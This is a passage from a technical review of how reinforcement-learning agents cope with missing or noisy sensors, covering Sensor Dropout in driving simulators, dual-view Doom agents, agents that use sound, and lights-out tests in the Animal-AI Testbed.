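- the car's physical state, which is ten numbers for its speed, its position and angle relative to the centre of the track, and the rotation of its wheels and engine
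- a laser scanner with 19 beams
- a forward camera with a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

The ten numbers entered the shared part of the network directly. The scan and the image each passed through convolutional layers first. The network then concatenated all the features.

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so an agent can't compare the value of every possible action as a DQN does. Liu and colleagues used two algorithms that avoid this comparison. DDPG trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their value. NAF restricts the value estimate to a shape with a single peak, so the best action is always at the peak.

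Their training method, Sensor Dropout, is a variant of dropout that switches off all the features from a sensor at once instead of random units. *ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) had already dropped whole channels at random in a gesture-recognition system that placed first among 17 teams in a competition. It separately pretrained the part of the network that handled each channel. Sensor Dropout needs neither this pretraining nor a second stage like that of Bohez and colleagues.

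A list c of ones and zeros records which of the M sensors are on. There are 2^M such lists, and Liu and colleagues exclude the one in which every sensor is off. That leaves

N = 2^M − 1

possible subsets, from which the method draws one at random. If subset j has probability pⱼ, the chance that sensor i is on is the sum of pⱼ over all the subsets that include it.

Three sensors have seven non-empty subsets, and Liu and colleagues gave each subset the same probability. The camera is in four of them: the camera alone, the camera with either of the other sensors, and all three together. The same is true of the other two sensors, so each is on with probability 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The agent trains with its full input in only one draw out of seven. If a separate coin toss decided whether each sensor was on, all three would be off in one draw out of eight, and the agent would have no sensor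 input.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities could change with the sensors' actual reliability while the agent is running, but they left this for later work. Such a scheme could also represent common-cause failures by giving extra weight to subsets that lack two sensors at once.

### Rescaling the features that remain

Switching off a sensor lowers the total signal that reaches the next layer. Sensor Dropout compensates by multiplying the remaining features by

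α = (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_M) / (the sum of Kᵢ over the sensors that are on)

where Kᵢ is the number of features from sensor i. Ordinary dropout uses a fixed factor, but here the factor depends on which sensors are missing and how many features they had.

In the racing agent, the camera supplies 87.9 per cent of the combined features. α is therefore 1 / 0.879, or about 1.14, when only the camera is on, and 1 / (1 − 0.879), or about 8.3, when only the camera is off. It is larger still when only the laser scanner or only the physical state is on. Three of the seven subsets lack the camera, so during training the agent often receives its other readings at more than eight times their usual size.

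This scaling keeps the total signal steady only if features from different sensors tend to be of similar size, because the formula uses only the number of features, not their size. It also changes the meaning of the physical readings, because these enter the shared layers directly. If the camera fails, a speed of 20 arrives as about 165. The network has to learn that both numbers can stand for the same speed, which it can do only by training with the camera off.

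### Making the sub-policies agree

A network trained in this way contains a sub-policy for each subset of sensors, and nothing described so far makes these sub-policies choose similar actions. If the laser scanner cut in and out, the steering could jump each time. Liu and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training tries to reduce alongside its main objective:

L = λ Σᵢ (μ_c(sᵢ) − μ̃_c\*(sᵢ))²

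The sum runs over a batch of stored situations sᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. μ_c(sᵢ) is the network's action with sensor subset c. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, marked by the tilde. The critic estimates the value of the copy's actions under different subsets, and c\* is the subset with the highest total over the batch. The penalty pulls the other sub-policies towards the copy's actions under c\*.

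Liu (2017), in *High Dimensional Planning and Learning for Off-Road Driving*, a master's thesis that covers the same experiments in more detail, reports how much the actions varied between subsets of sensors:

| Algorithm and action | Ordinary training | Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout with auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAF, steering | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| NAF, acceleration | 0.456 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
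| DDPG, steering | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| DDPG, acceleration | 0.571 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

Sensor Dropout accounts for most of the reduction in three of the four rows. In the fourth, steering with NAF, the auxiliary loss accounts for most of it. These figures measure how closely the sub-policies agree, not how well they drive, since sub-policies that all steered off the track in the same way would also have a variance near zero. In the driving tests, however, policies trained with the auxiliary loss tended to transfer better to other environments.

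### The result under noise

The best-known result for Sensor Dropout concerns noisy sensors rather than missing ones. Liu and colleagues trained their policies on perfect readings, then added mild Gaussian noise, which shifts each reading by a small random amount. The reward fell from 25,400 to 22,900 points (9.8 per cent) for the policy with Sensor Dropout, and from 15,100 to 7,300 (51.7 per cent) for the baseline. The conference abstract of *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* rounds these losses to 10 and 50 per cent.

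The baseline consisted of three policies, each trained with one sensor, and a controller that learned which to follow at each moment. It never combined readings from two sensors, and its score without noise was already about 40 per cent lower. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dropping sensors from the effect of fusing them. Scores with Sensor Dropout also had a spread of 6,000 points under noise, more than twice the average loss. Liu and colleagues reported the best policy they had trained.

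A fairer baseline is a fused policy trained without Sensor Dropout, which the thesis includes in its charts. With NAF, this policy was sensitive to noise, especially in the laser scanner. Sensor Dropout made it much steadier but slightly reduced its performance on clean input.

*Deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving* (Osman, 2019) made the same kind of comparison, also in TORCS, using PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Under noise, the ordinary PPO agent earned about 59 per cent less reward than the agent with Sensor Dropout. Blocking sensors gave a similar result.

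Liu and colleagues found that Sensor Dropout made learning much faster but led to slightly lower final training scores. Osman also found lower training scores but needed more training time, so the faster learning may depend on the algorithm.

*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) showed that training a fused perception model for standard robustness does not guarantee robustness to corruption of a single source. A policy that performs well under general noise may therefore not cope with one faulty sensor.

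### The result with sensors missing

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues blocked some of the sensors at random. The fused policy without Sensor Dropout did poorly. Ordinary dropout helped somewhat, and Sensor Dropout helped much more. The camera mattered most. Without it, the first two policies performed much worse, while the policy with Sensor Dropout could drive even when the laser scanner was also off.

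With the camera and the scanner both off, the agent still received its exact speed, its distance from the centre of the track and its angle to the track, so its driving was less impressive than driving blind would be. An agent can stay on an empty track for a long time by steering back towards the centre, although it can't detect a bend until it reaches it. In traffic, those ten numbers would give it no information about the other cars.

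The test may also have exaggerated the weakness of the other policies. Liu and colleagues describe blocking some sensors and rescaling the rest by the formula above, apparently for every policy in the comparison. A policy trained without Sensor Dropout would then have lost its camera and received its remaining readings at 8.3 times the size used in its training. The rescaling could have caused some of its failure.

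Their own measurements make this plausible. They calculated how strongly each policy's actions responded to small changes in the physical and laser features, and divided this by the response to small changes in the image features, so a ratio of 1 means equal influence. Without Sensor Dropout, the ratios ranged from 1.46 to 1.72, so these policies responded more strongly to the physical and laser features, which the rescaling enlarged. With Sensor Dropout, the ratios ranged from 1.09 to 1.28. A test that blocked the camera and left the other readings at their normal size would show how much of the failure came from losing the image.

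Dropping sensors from the start of training worked here, although it had failed for Bohez and colleagues. The rescaling may have helped, and so may the difference in tasks. On an empty track, each of the three sensors gives the agent some idea of how the car is placed on the road, so the best action usually remains clear. In the arena, only the remote scanners could detect a can behind the robot.

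In both documents, Sensor Dropout was tested only in simulation. The thesis describes field tests of a full-size all-terrain vehicle, but they evaluated a conventional route planner. Liu lists real robots among the next steps for the learned controller.

### Knowing which sensor to switch off

Liu and colleagues assumed that the system had already detected the failure. Switching off the failed sensors and calculating α both require knowing which sensors are working. If a failure goes undetected, as when a hand covers the lens, the network receives the features of a black image at their normal weight. Some later work on masked training makes the same assumption.

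Reichlin and colleagues tried to remove the need for a separate fault detector. Their network converts each sensor's reading into an estimate zᵢ of the current situation. It also predicts the situation, ẑ, from its previous estimate and the last action. It then averages the sensors' estimates, giving each one a weight proportional to

1 / (‖zᵢ − ẑ‖ + δ)

where ‖zᵢ − ẑ‖ is the distance between the estimate and the prediction, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A sensor that suddenly disagrees with the prediction loses most of its influence. Training arranges the estimates so that distance roughly reflects how many actions separate two situations, which means that a large distance marks a change too big to have happened in one step.

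This network trained only on intact input. In the object-sliding task, it scored between 7.3 and 8.9 no matter which of the three streams failed. Unlike a policy that joins its streams, it also stayed fairly reliable when failures lasted ten frames. However, the method assumes that actions have predictable effects, and its advantage depends on a sound prediction to compare the sensors with. All these tests were done in simulation.

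*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes another agent that chooses which sensors to ignore. It treats readings as suspect when they are surprising under its internal model, and it also trains with dropped sensors. At least one sensor remained unaffected in every experiment.

### What random dropping can cost

Dropping inputs at random during training can harm a policy even when every sensor works. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) studied a real two-armed robot that learned from demonstrations. A policy trained by dropping a randomly chosen type of input failed on many tasks with its vision intact.

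A policy can also respond to an unreliable sensor by learning to ignore it. When Rasool and colleagues trained their robot arms with holes in the depth images and a map that marked the holes, the policies hardly used depth at all and did no better than policies with colour alone. Giving them complete depth images after training did not measurably improve their performance. Such a policy is robust to losing the sensor but does not benefit from having one. Filling the holes with nearby values and marking every pixel as valid restored most of the benefit of depth, so marking missing data in the input does not always help.

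These holes affected part of one image in almost every frame. Sensor Dropout instead removes a whole sensor in some training draws and leaves it intact in others, so the policy still benefits from using that sensor.

Sensor Dropout also cannot drop anything if the agent has only one input stream. With M = 1, the only permitted subset (2¹ − 1 = 1) contains that one sensor. An agent that plays Doom from the screen alone would need a second stream to use the method.

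## 2018: a Doom agent with two views of the same screen

Sobh and Darwish gave a Doom agent two small pictures cut from the same game screen as separate inputs, one showing the whole scene and the other its centre. They trained it with both pictures intact, then blacked out one or both at various rates and measured how much of its score it kept. Using two pictures made the agent more robust in one of the two games they tried and less robust in the other.

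### Two small pictures in place of a large one

The usual input for an agent of this type is a frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Sobh and Darwish replaced it with two pictures of 42 by 42:

- a wide view (their "generic view"), which is the whole frame at half the resolution
- a centre view, which is the middle of the frame at full resolution.

This halves the input, from 7,056 pixels to 3,528. The centre view covers a quarter of the frame's area with 1,764 pixels. The wide view covers the whole frame but has only 441 pixels for that quarter, so an agent that loses its centre view loses detail there. Everything outside the centre appears only in the wide view, so an agent that loses that view loses most of the scene.

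The network processes the two views in separate streams, using a layer of 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and then a layer of 32 filters of 4 by 4. The results then pass through a fully connected layer of 256 units and an LSTM of the same size. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the value of the current situation.

Halving the pixels cut the number of parameters by almost 30 per cent. The reduction comes from the fully connected layer, which has fewer inputs when the pictures are smaller. Much of the network doesn't depend on the size of the picture. For example, an LSTM with 256 cells and 256 inputs has about 525,000 parameters in either case.

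The agent learns by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that DeepMind published in 2016. Like DDPG, it has an actor and a critic, which here are the two outputs of one network. The agent compares the critic's estimate of the value, V, with R, the return its actions led to, and changes the policy's weights in the direction

(Rₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + β ∇H

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action taken, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The update makes an action more likely if its result was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse. The entropy H is highest when all actions are equally likely. Adding it with a small weight (β = 0.01) keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. Training also moves the critic's estimates towards the returns.

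A3C needs no replay memory. Several copies of the agent, eight in this case, play separate games at the same time and update one shared network, so it learns from varied experience.

### Earlier networks with a close-up

Karpathy, Toderici and colleagues had already paired a whole picture with a close-up in *Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), to sort a million YouTube videos into 487 sports. They split each frame of 178 by 178 pixels into two streams. The "context" stream was the whole frame shrunk to 89 by 89, and the "fovea" stream, named after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, was the middle 89 by 89 pixels at full resolution.

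The two small streams were meant to make the network faster. Training took a month, and the two-stream network processed up to 20 clips a second, compared with about 5 for a network that read full frames. The design relies on the fact that people tend to keep the subject in the middle of the shot.

The split did not reduce accuracy. The network's first guess was right for 60.0 per cent of videos with both streams, 59.3 per cent with the full frame, 56.0 per cent with the context stream alone, and 49.9 per cent with the fovea stream alone. The one-stream networks seem to have been separate models, so Karpathy and colleagues measured how much information each stream carries, not what happens to a two-stream network when one stream fails.

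An earlier Doom agent, F1, also used this idea. It won the first track of the 2016 Doom competition, and Wu and Tian (2017) describe it in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*. F1 had no LSTM and took as input the last four frames and an enlarged copy of the centre of each, all scaled to 120 by 120 pixels. The same first-layer filters processed both the frames and the close-ups, whereas Sobh and Darwish kept their two views in separate streams.

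F1 scored 559 points (kills minus suicides), 35 per cent more than the runner-up, Lample and Chaplot's agent. Wu and Tian credit the close-ups with a large improvement in aim but don't compare F1 with a version without them. F1 also trained against gradually stronger opponents and followed some hand-written rules, so its win is weak evidence that the close-ups helped.

Wu and Tian tested F1 with altered input, though not with missing views. On the competition map, F1 normally averaged 10.3 points a game. When they filled all four places in its input with the current frame, which removed any sign of motion, it averaged 8.5. When they supplied the four correct frames in reverse order, which gave it misleading information about motion, it averaged only 2.4.

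A 2017 entrant called Axon used five pictures at different scales: the original screen, three crops of its middle and a zoom on the crosshair. It took third place in the first track that year, according to Wydmuch and colleagues. Sobh and Darwish cite neither Karpathy's network nor F1, and may have arrived at the design independently. Their new contribution was to black out the views one at a time.

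### A monster and a floor of acid

Sobh and Darwish used two standard ViZDoom scenarios. In the shooting scenario, the agent stands against one wall of a rectangular room, and a monster that never moves stands somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or fire. It earns 100 points for killing the monster, which takes one hit, and loses a point for every action. The game ends when the monster dies or after 300 frames.

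In the medical-kit scenario, an acid floor steadily drains the agent's health, and the agent survives by collecting medical kits scattered across the floor. It can turn left, turn right or walk forwards. It earns a point for staying alive and 5 points for each kit. An episode lasts up to 2,100 frames, or one minute of play.

The agent repeated each action for four frames, so it made at most 75 decisions in the first scenario and 525 in the second.

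The dual-view and single-view agents learned at about the same speed and reached similar levels in both games. Sobh and Darwish also trained an agent on the wide view alone, which never learned to finish the shooting game as quickly as the others because the small picture was too coarse for accurate aim. In the medical-kit game it learned a good policy, though not quite as good as the others. The centre view therefore helped when the visual input was intact.

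Sobh and Darwish also calculated how strongly the network's outputs responded to each pixel. In the shooting game, the outputs were sensitive to pixels around the monster in both views, most clearly in the centre view. The network had learned to use both views, but the calculation doesn't show how the agent would act with only one.

### Blacking out the views

In the robustness test, each view had its own frame drop probability, the chance that the agent received a black picture instead of that view's frame. Sobh and Darwish tried five probabilities for each view, which made 25 combinations per game, and ran the single-view agent at the same five probabilities. They normalised the scores so that 0 means no better than an untrained agent.

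The fairest comparison between the two designs sets every view to the same probability:

| Frame drop probability | Shooting, dual | Shooting, single | Medical kits, dual | Medical kits, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 79.3% | 55.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 63.6% | 31.3% | 49.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.5% | 24.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |

In the shooting game, the dual-view agent kept 7 to 9 percentage points more of its score at every rate. In the medical-kit game, it kept 27 points less at a probability of 0.2 and 18 points less at 0.5. The article's abstract calls the dual-view agent more robust without limiting the claim to the shooting game.

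Sobh and Darwish do acknowledge the medical-kit result in the body of the article. They explain it by the demands of the task, since shooting needs detail from straight ahead, while finding kits needs a view of the whole area. The scores with only one view failing fit this explanation:

| Drop probability of the failing view | Shooting, wide view fails | Shooting, centre view fails | Medical kits, wide view fails | Medical kits, centre view fails |
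|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 95.3% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 88.8% | 37.7% | 76.2% |
| 0.8 | 47.6% | 87.1% | 25.5% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 20.0% | 72.8% |

The agent depended more on its wide view in both games, and much more so when looking for medical kits. With the wide view permanently black, it kept only a fifth of its score in that game.

However, the importance of the wide view doesn't explain why two views did worse than one. When the wide view failed with probability 0.2 and the centre view never failed, the dual-view agent kept 73.0 per cent of its medical-kit score. The single-view agent kept 82.9 per cent when its only view failed at the same rate. During these failures, the dual-view agent still received the centre view, while the single-view agent received no image.

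A likely cause is that training never paired a black wide view with a live centre view. The shared layers received mismatched features, and the LSTM may have stored the result. A completely black input was just as unfamiliar to the single-view agent, but it produced the same features every time, so it may have disturbed the agent's memory less. Bohez and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when a robot with only one of its three scanners working did worse than random.

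Memory may have helped the agent in the shooting game. The agent kept 87.1 per cent of its score when the centre view was black 80 per cent of the time, but only 60.6 per cent when that view was always black. Occasional close-ups were apparently almost as good as constant ones. Since the monster stands still, an agent that has seen it clearly once needs only to keep track of its own sideways steps. But the agent could also wait for a clear close-up before firing, which takes no memory. Testing an agent without an LSTM would have separated these explanations, but Sobh and Darwish did not do this.

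### When splitting the picture pays

Splitting a picture into two streams makes partial losses more common and total losses rarer. If each view fails independently with probability 0.2, both views work 64 per cent of the time, exactly one works 32 per cent of the time, and both are black 4 per cent of the time. A single view with the same failure rate is black 20 per cent of the time. Whether splitting the picture is worthwhile depends on how well the agent plays when only one of its two views works.

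The published tables allow a simple calculation for faults that last a whole game. Let p be the probability that a view fails, w the normalised score with only the wide view working, and c the score with only the centre view working. The expected scores are

dual view: (1 − p)² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (w + c) + p² × 0

single view: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = p(1 − p)(w + c − 1)

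The factor p(1 − p) is positive unless failure is impossible or certain, so splitting raises the expected score only if w + c is greater than 1. That is, the two one-view scores must add up to more than the score with everything working.

They add up to 0.606 + 0.417 = 1.023 in the shooting game, just above the threshold, and 0.728 + 0.200 = 0.928 in the medical-kit game, just below it. Even at p = 0.5, where the difference is largest, splitting would gain only 0.6 percentage points in the shooting game and lose only 1.8 points in the medical-kit game.

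Sobh and Darwish did not make this calculation. It assumes that each view fails independently and with the same probability as the single view, and that the two agents play equally well with intact input. The learning curves suggest that they do, but the normalised scores can't confirm it because they compare each agent only with itself.

The calculation also uses Sobh and Darwish's assumption that an agent with only black input scores 0. If both agents scored z instead, the condition would become w + c > 1 + z. In the shooting game, a z of 0.03 would be enough to reverse the result. Such a score is plausible, since an agent that happened to walk along the wall while firing would sometimes hit the monster.

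In the tables, the effects are much larger when the views flicker during a game. At a drop probability of 0.2, the formula predicts a gain of 0.4 points in the shooting game, where the measured gain was 7.2, and a loss of 1.2 points in the medical-kit game, where the measured loss was 27.0. The formula was not meant for flicker, which lets an agent carry information from one moment to the next. But the size of the gap suggests that how the network handles a changing mixture of live and black pictures matters more than the odds of losing a view.

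An engineer might accept a lower average score to get fewer total failures. With p = 0.2, splitting cuts the chance of a completely blind game from 20 to 4 per cent. For a robot that has to be able to stop safely, keeping even poor control with one view could matter more than a lower average, a benefit that Doom scores don't measure.

### Two views, one camera

The assumption that the two views fail independently is the hardest to defend. Both views come from the same frame, so any fault before the software splits the frame affects both. A dead camera, a loose cable, a hand over the lens or a dark room would turn both pictures black. In these common-cause failures, the dual-view agent has no more information than the single-view agent.

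Only a fault after the cut, such as a crash in the program that shrinks the frame, could black out one view and leave the other intact. Suppose the camera fails in 5 per cent of games and each stream after the cut fails independently in 1 per cent. The single-view agent would be blind in 5.95 per cent of games and the dual-view agent in 5.01 per cent. The second stream would prevent nearly all the total blackouts caused by software faults, but none of those caused by the camera.

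Partial damage to the picture could affect one view or both. Dirt near the edge of the lens, for example, would spoil part of the wide view but leave the centre view clean, while dirt in the middle would spoil both.

Common-cause failure also matters for the flicker results. If a single camera supplies both views and flickers with probability 0.2, both views are black together 20 per cent of the time and never separately. In the test, each view had its own flicker probability, and with both set to 0.2 they would have been black together only about 4 per cent of the time. None of the 25 combinations represents a flickering camera, so the 86.5 per cent that the dual-view agent kept in the shooting game does not predict how it would play with one.

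Two physical cameras, one with a wide lens and one with a long lens, would fail more independently. They could still share a power supply, and neither would work in the dark.

### What the tables can support

The dual-view agent could still play after losing either view completely, which is the strongest part of Sobh and Darwish's case. Depending on which view remained, it kept 61 or 42 per cent of its score in the shooting game and 73 or 20 per cent in the medical-kit game.

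The shooting result also holds over a range of conditions. When the wide view failed with probability 0.2 and the centre view with probability 0.5, the dual-view agent kept 80.6 per cent of its score, slightly more than the single-view agent kept when its only view failed with probability 0.2. The smaller network also learned both tasks about as well as the larger one.

The reliability of the exact percentages is harder to judge because Sobh and Darwish don't report how much results varied between separate training runs. Their learning curves average eight parallel learners, but those learners share one network, so they count as a single run. Sobh and Darwish also don't state how many games each percentage averages over.

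The tables give a rough idea of the noise, because in several places the score rises when more input is removed, which should normally lower it. In the medical-kit game, with the wide view dropped half the time, the agent scored 23.5 per cent when the centre view was black 80 per cent of the time and 26.4 per cent when it was always black. If chance can move a score by about three points, a sum of 1.023 can't be distinguished from 1, and the shooting agent may not meet the condition for whole-game faults. The 27-point loss in the medical-kit game is too large to be explained by such noise, though a different training run might have produced a different agent.

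The text and a table also give different figures for the shooting game when only the wide view fails, at a probability of 0.2. The figure is 96.6 per cent in the text and 90.6 per cent in the table. The other figures in the same sentence match the table, so the text probably contains a misprint. Both exceed the single-view agent's 79.3 per cent, so the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

The most important missing control is an agent trained with dropped inputs. Liu and colleagues had published Sensor Dropout a year earlier, and it can be used with only two views. Each draw would select both views, the wide view alone or the centre view alone, and each view would be on in two draws out of three. Such training might raise w and c, and therefore the benefit of splitting.

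The wide-view-only agent learned a good policy for collecting medical kits from the same 42 by 42 pixels that remained when the dual-view agent lost its centre view. This suggests that the dual-view agent could have done better with those pixels. Sobh and Darwish show the wide-view-only agent's learning curve but don't give its final score on the normalised scale. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the dual-view agent's 27-point loss came from missing detail and how much from unfamiliar input.

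### The driving test that did not follow

Sobh and Darwish proposed testing the same architecture next on self-driving cars in TORCS, but no such test seems to have appeared. The closest is Osman's Sensor Dropout test, in which the agent had separate sensors rather than two views from one camera.

Sobh's work moved on to driving with *End-To-End Multi-Modal Sensors Fusion System For Urban Automated Driving* (Al Sallab, Sobh and colleagues, 2018), which combined a camera with a laser scanner (lidar) in the city-driving simulator CARLA. The system converted the camera image into a map of labelled objects and the laser readings into a grid, and it drove best with both. A camera and a laser scanner can fail separately, so they are a better pair for surviving faults than two crops of one picture. But Al Sallab and colleagues judged the system by how well it drove in a new environment, not with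 a sensor missing.

A year later, Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues reviewed the field in *Exploring Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Autonomous Driving Systems* and were critical of such simulators. They described most work on reinforcement learning for driving as "toy examples" that relied on controlled settings such as TORCS and CARLA. By that standard, the proposed driving test would have been only a first step.

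### Doom agents that can hear

Sound gives a Doom agent a second input that doesn't come from the screen. It can also carry information about things out of view, such as an opponent firing in the next room. On a robot, a microphone and a camera are separate devices, so one could keep working when the other fails.

Woubie, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Do Autonomous Agents Benefit from Hearing?*, trained a DQN to find a red pillar in a building with five rooms. The agent received a 40-by-40-pixel image and a speech sample whose pitch rose as the agent approached the pillar. It reached the pillar in about 40 per cent of games with the image alone and about 90 per cent with sound added, though the article's text and table give slightly different figures. The sound made the task much easier because its pitch indicated the distance to the pillar, which ordinary noises don't indicate directly.

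Woubie and colleagues also trained agents that received sound with a probability of 20 or 50 per cent at each step. These agents lost about 1,000 points a game, compared with about 800 for agents that always had sound and 1,500 for agents that never had it. Intermittent sound therefore still helped agents that had trained with it, although the picture was always present.

In *Agents that Listen*, Hegde, Kanervisto and Petrenko (2021) built a version of ViZDoom that supplies the game's stereo sound fast enough for large-scale training. At each decision, the agent receives the sound produced since its previous decision, which lasts 114 milliseconds in most of their tasks. The network converts the sound into a frequency spectrum, joins the resulting features to the image features, and passes both to a recurrent layer.

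One group of agents trained with picture and sound, and another with the picture alone. The best agent from each group then played each other in 100 four-minute duels. The agent with sound won 53, lost 31 and drew 16. In another 100 duels against a copy of itself that received only silence, it won 74, lost 17 and drew 9.

The silenced copy won 17 of 100 duels against an opponent that the vision-only agent had beaten in 31 of 100. A gap this large would be unusual by chance, though the comparison involves only one trained agent of each kind. It suggests that an agent that learns to use sound and then loses it plays worse than one that never had sound, even though both have the same intact picture.

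Replacing missing sound with silence is especially misleading because silence is also a normal input. In a duel, it can mean that the opponent is far away or not firing. The agent received no flag indicating that its sound had been removed, so it may have acted as if no one was near.

Hegde and colleagues did not run the opposite test, in which the screen goes black and the sound continues, but one of their observations suggests that an agent might do well in it. When an agent had to find the pillar playing a particular tune, it sometimes backed towards pillars, steering by sound. They concluded that the picture was often unnecessary in that task. In a duel, an agent could roughly locate gunfire by sound, but it would be unable to detect walls, which make no noise.

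### Newer Doom agents

No one appears to have repeated the blackout test on a Doom agent published in 2025 or 2026. In *Gunner*, Sun and Zhang (2025) improved on Lample and Chaplot's design with a 15-layer image network and kept the LSTM. Their agent averaged 312 points (kills minus suicides) in 15-minute deathmatches, compared with 254 for a plain recurrent agent. It has a single view of the screen, which they left intact when comparing training methods, networks and scenarios.

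In the thesis *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, which appeared online in 2025, Huang (2024) added a fourth channel to the colour image that labels each pixel with the type of object it shows. Agents with this channel did better than agents with colour alone, including on the training map with altered textures and on unfamiliar maps. These tests changed the appearance of the environment but did not remove any part of the image.

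The label channel also has a version of the common-cause problem. In the main experiments, Huang took perfect labels from the game engine, which would keep supplying them even if the colour image turned black. On a real robot, a second network would have to work out the labels from the same camera image, so losing the image would mean losing the labels too.

The agent in *A Memory Driven Self-learning Combat Agent Architecture in a 3D Virtual Environment* (Zhang, Wei and Fang, 2025) comes closest to having everything such a test would need. It learns by A3C, receives both picture and sound, and stores features from the last five seconds. It performed about as well as an agent without sound or memory, but took much less time to train. But Zhang and colleagues trained the comparison agent separately, and did not black out the picture or silence the sound for an agent that had learned to rely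 on both.

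## 2019 to 2026: testing agents in the dark and with damaged images

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested agents they had built themselves. From 2019, shared benchmarks let researchers give many different agents the same test. The Animal-AI Testbed switches off the lights in a virtual animal laboratory, while RobustNav and NavTrust damage the images that navigation agents receive.

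### An animal laboratory with a light switch

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a simulated arena for experiments borrowed from research on animal behaviour. The agent is a ball one unit across in a square arena 40 units wide. It has one forward camera, moves forwards or backwards, and turns 6 degrees at a time. Its food is green and yellow balls, and touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the episode with a penalty. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which favours speed.

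When an experimenter switches the lights off, the software replaces the camera image with a black one. The Animal-AI Testbed uses this in one of its ten levels, Internal Modelling, which repeats simpler tasks, such as finding food or avoiding red floor, with periods of darkness. In some tests the lights go on and off at regular intervals, and in others they go out after a certain time.

The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks with three variants each, or 90 tests per level. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) count a test as passed if the agent's total reward exceeds a threshold, which usually requires collecting as much food as possible within the time limit. They designed the dark tests to measure whether agents can build accurate predictive models of their surroundings.

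Darkness does not cut off all the agent's information, because the environment reports the agent's own speed separately from the image. The agent can therefore work out where it is by dead reckoning, which means adding up its own movements:

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + 6° × dₜ

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + R(φₜ) vₜ

Here φ is the agent's heading, and d is 1 for a right turn, −1 for a left turn and 0 for no turn. The agent's position is p, and v is how far it moves forward and sideways in one step, relative to its heading. R(φ) converts v into the fixed directions of the arena.

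A network would have to learn this calculation, but the arena makes it easy because every turn is the same size and the speed reading comes straight from the simulator. A real robot would have to use wheel or motion sensors, whose small errors add up. The level therefore tests how an agent copes without sight when it can still sense its own motion almost perfectly.

### What the competition entries could do in the dark

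The Testbed was first used in a 2019 competition, for which 60 teams spent four months training agents without seeing any of the tests. The teams had the full environment, including the option to turn off the lights, and could build any training arenas they liked. A team could therefore have trained its agent in the dark, so the results differ from those of an agent whose camera fails without warning.

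The table combines figures from Crosby and colleagues with those on the Animal-AI Olympics competition website. For comparison, it also includes a level that changes the colours of walls and other objects, and one that hides food behind obstacles.

| Level (90 tests each) | Simple hand-coded agent | Best entry | Average of top ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights go out | 28.9% | 57.8% | 44% |
| Colours change | 26.7% | 54.4% | 36% |
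| Food moves out of sight | 0% | 25.6% | 9% |

Trrrrr, which won the competition, also did best in the dark, with 52 passes out of 90. It was trained with PPO, and its image network fed into an LSTM. Crosby and colleagues don't report results for a version without the LSTM, so we can't tell from its score how much the memory helped.

The top teams did slightly better when the lights went out than when the colours were changed, and much better than when food rolled behind a wall. Darkness hides more than a wall does, but an agent in a dark, open arena can often keep going in the direction it has already chosen. When the food is behind a wall, the agent usually has to choose a new route, and sometimes has to work out which of several walls the food is behind.

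The simple hand-coded agent's results support this explanation. The agent adds up the colours on the left and right sides of the image, then moves towards food and away from danger. As described, it has no memory and no model of the arena, yet it passed 26 of the 90 dark tests. At least those 26 tests, then, don't require the ability the level is named after.

### Why a rule-following agent did well

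A later article with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025), tested more agents on the full Testbed. One was a new hand-written agent that steers by 45 rays spread over the 60 degrees in front of it. Each ray gives the type and distance of the object it hits. The agent was competitive on only two of the ten levels, basic food retrieval and the dark tests.

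Voudouris and colleagues state that a lights-out period replaces all pixels or rays with zeros. The hand-written agent therefore had no more visual input than the others during these periods, so rays that kept working in the dark cannot explain this result.

A more likely explanation is that the hand-written agent kept going. In another experiment in the same article, it repeats its previous action whenever its rays detect nothing. If the version used on the Testbed follows the same rule, an agent heading for food when the lights go out will keep going.

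In an open arena, that is often enough. The agent turns in steps of 6 degrees, so it can always point to within 3 degrees of its target. Over 20 units, half the width of the arena, an error of up to 3 degrees takes it at most about 1.05 units off course (20 × sin 3°). The agent touches a food ball of its own size if their centres come within one unit of each other, so it would reach the food in almost every case. It succeeds because nothing is in the way, as did the car that received only black images on a straight road.

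Voudouris and colleagues also trained two agents, one with PPO and the other with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. Both agents received images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 25 million steps on a curriculum that added one level at a time. By the end, the curriculum included one variant of every task, so the agents had practised in the dark and already seen a third of the tests.

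A statistical model fitted to all the results gives a rough idea of how each agent did. It works with odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

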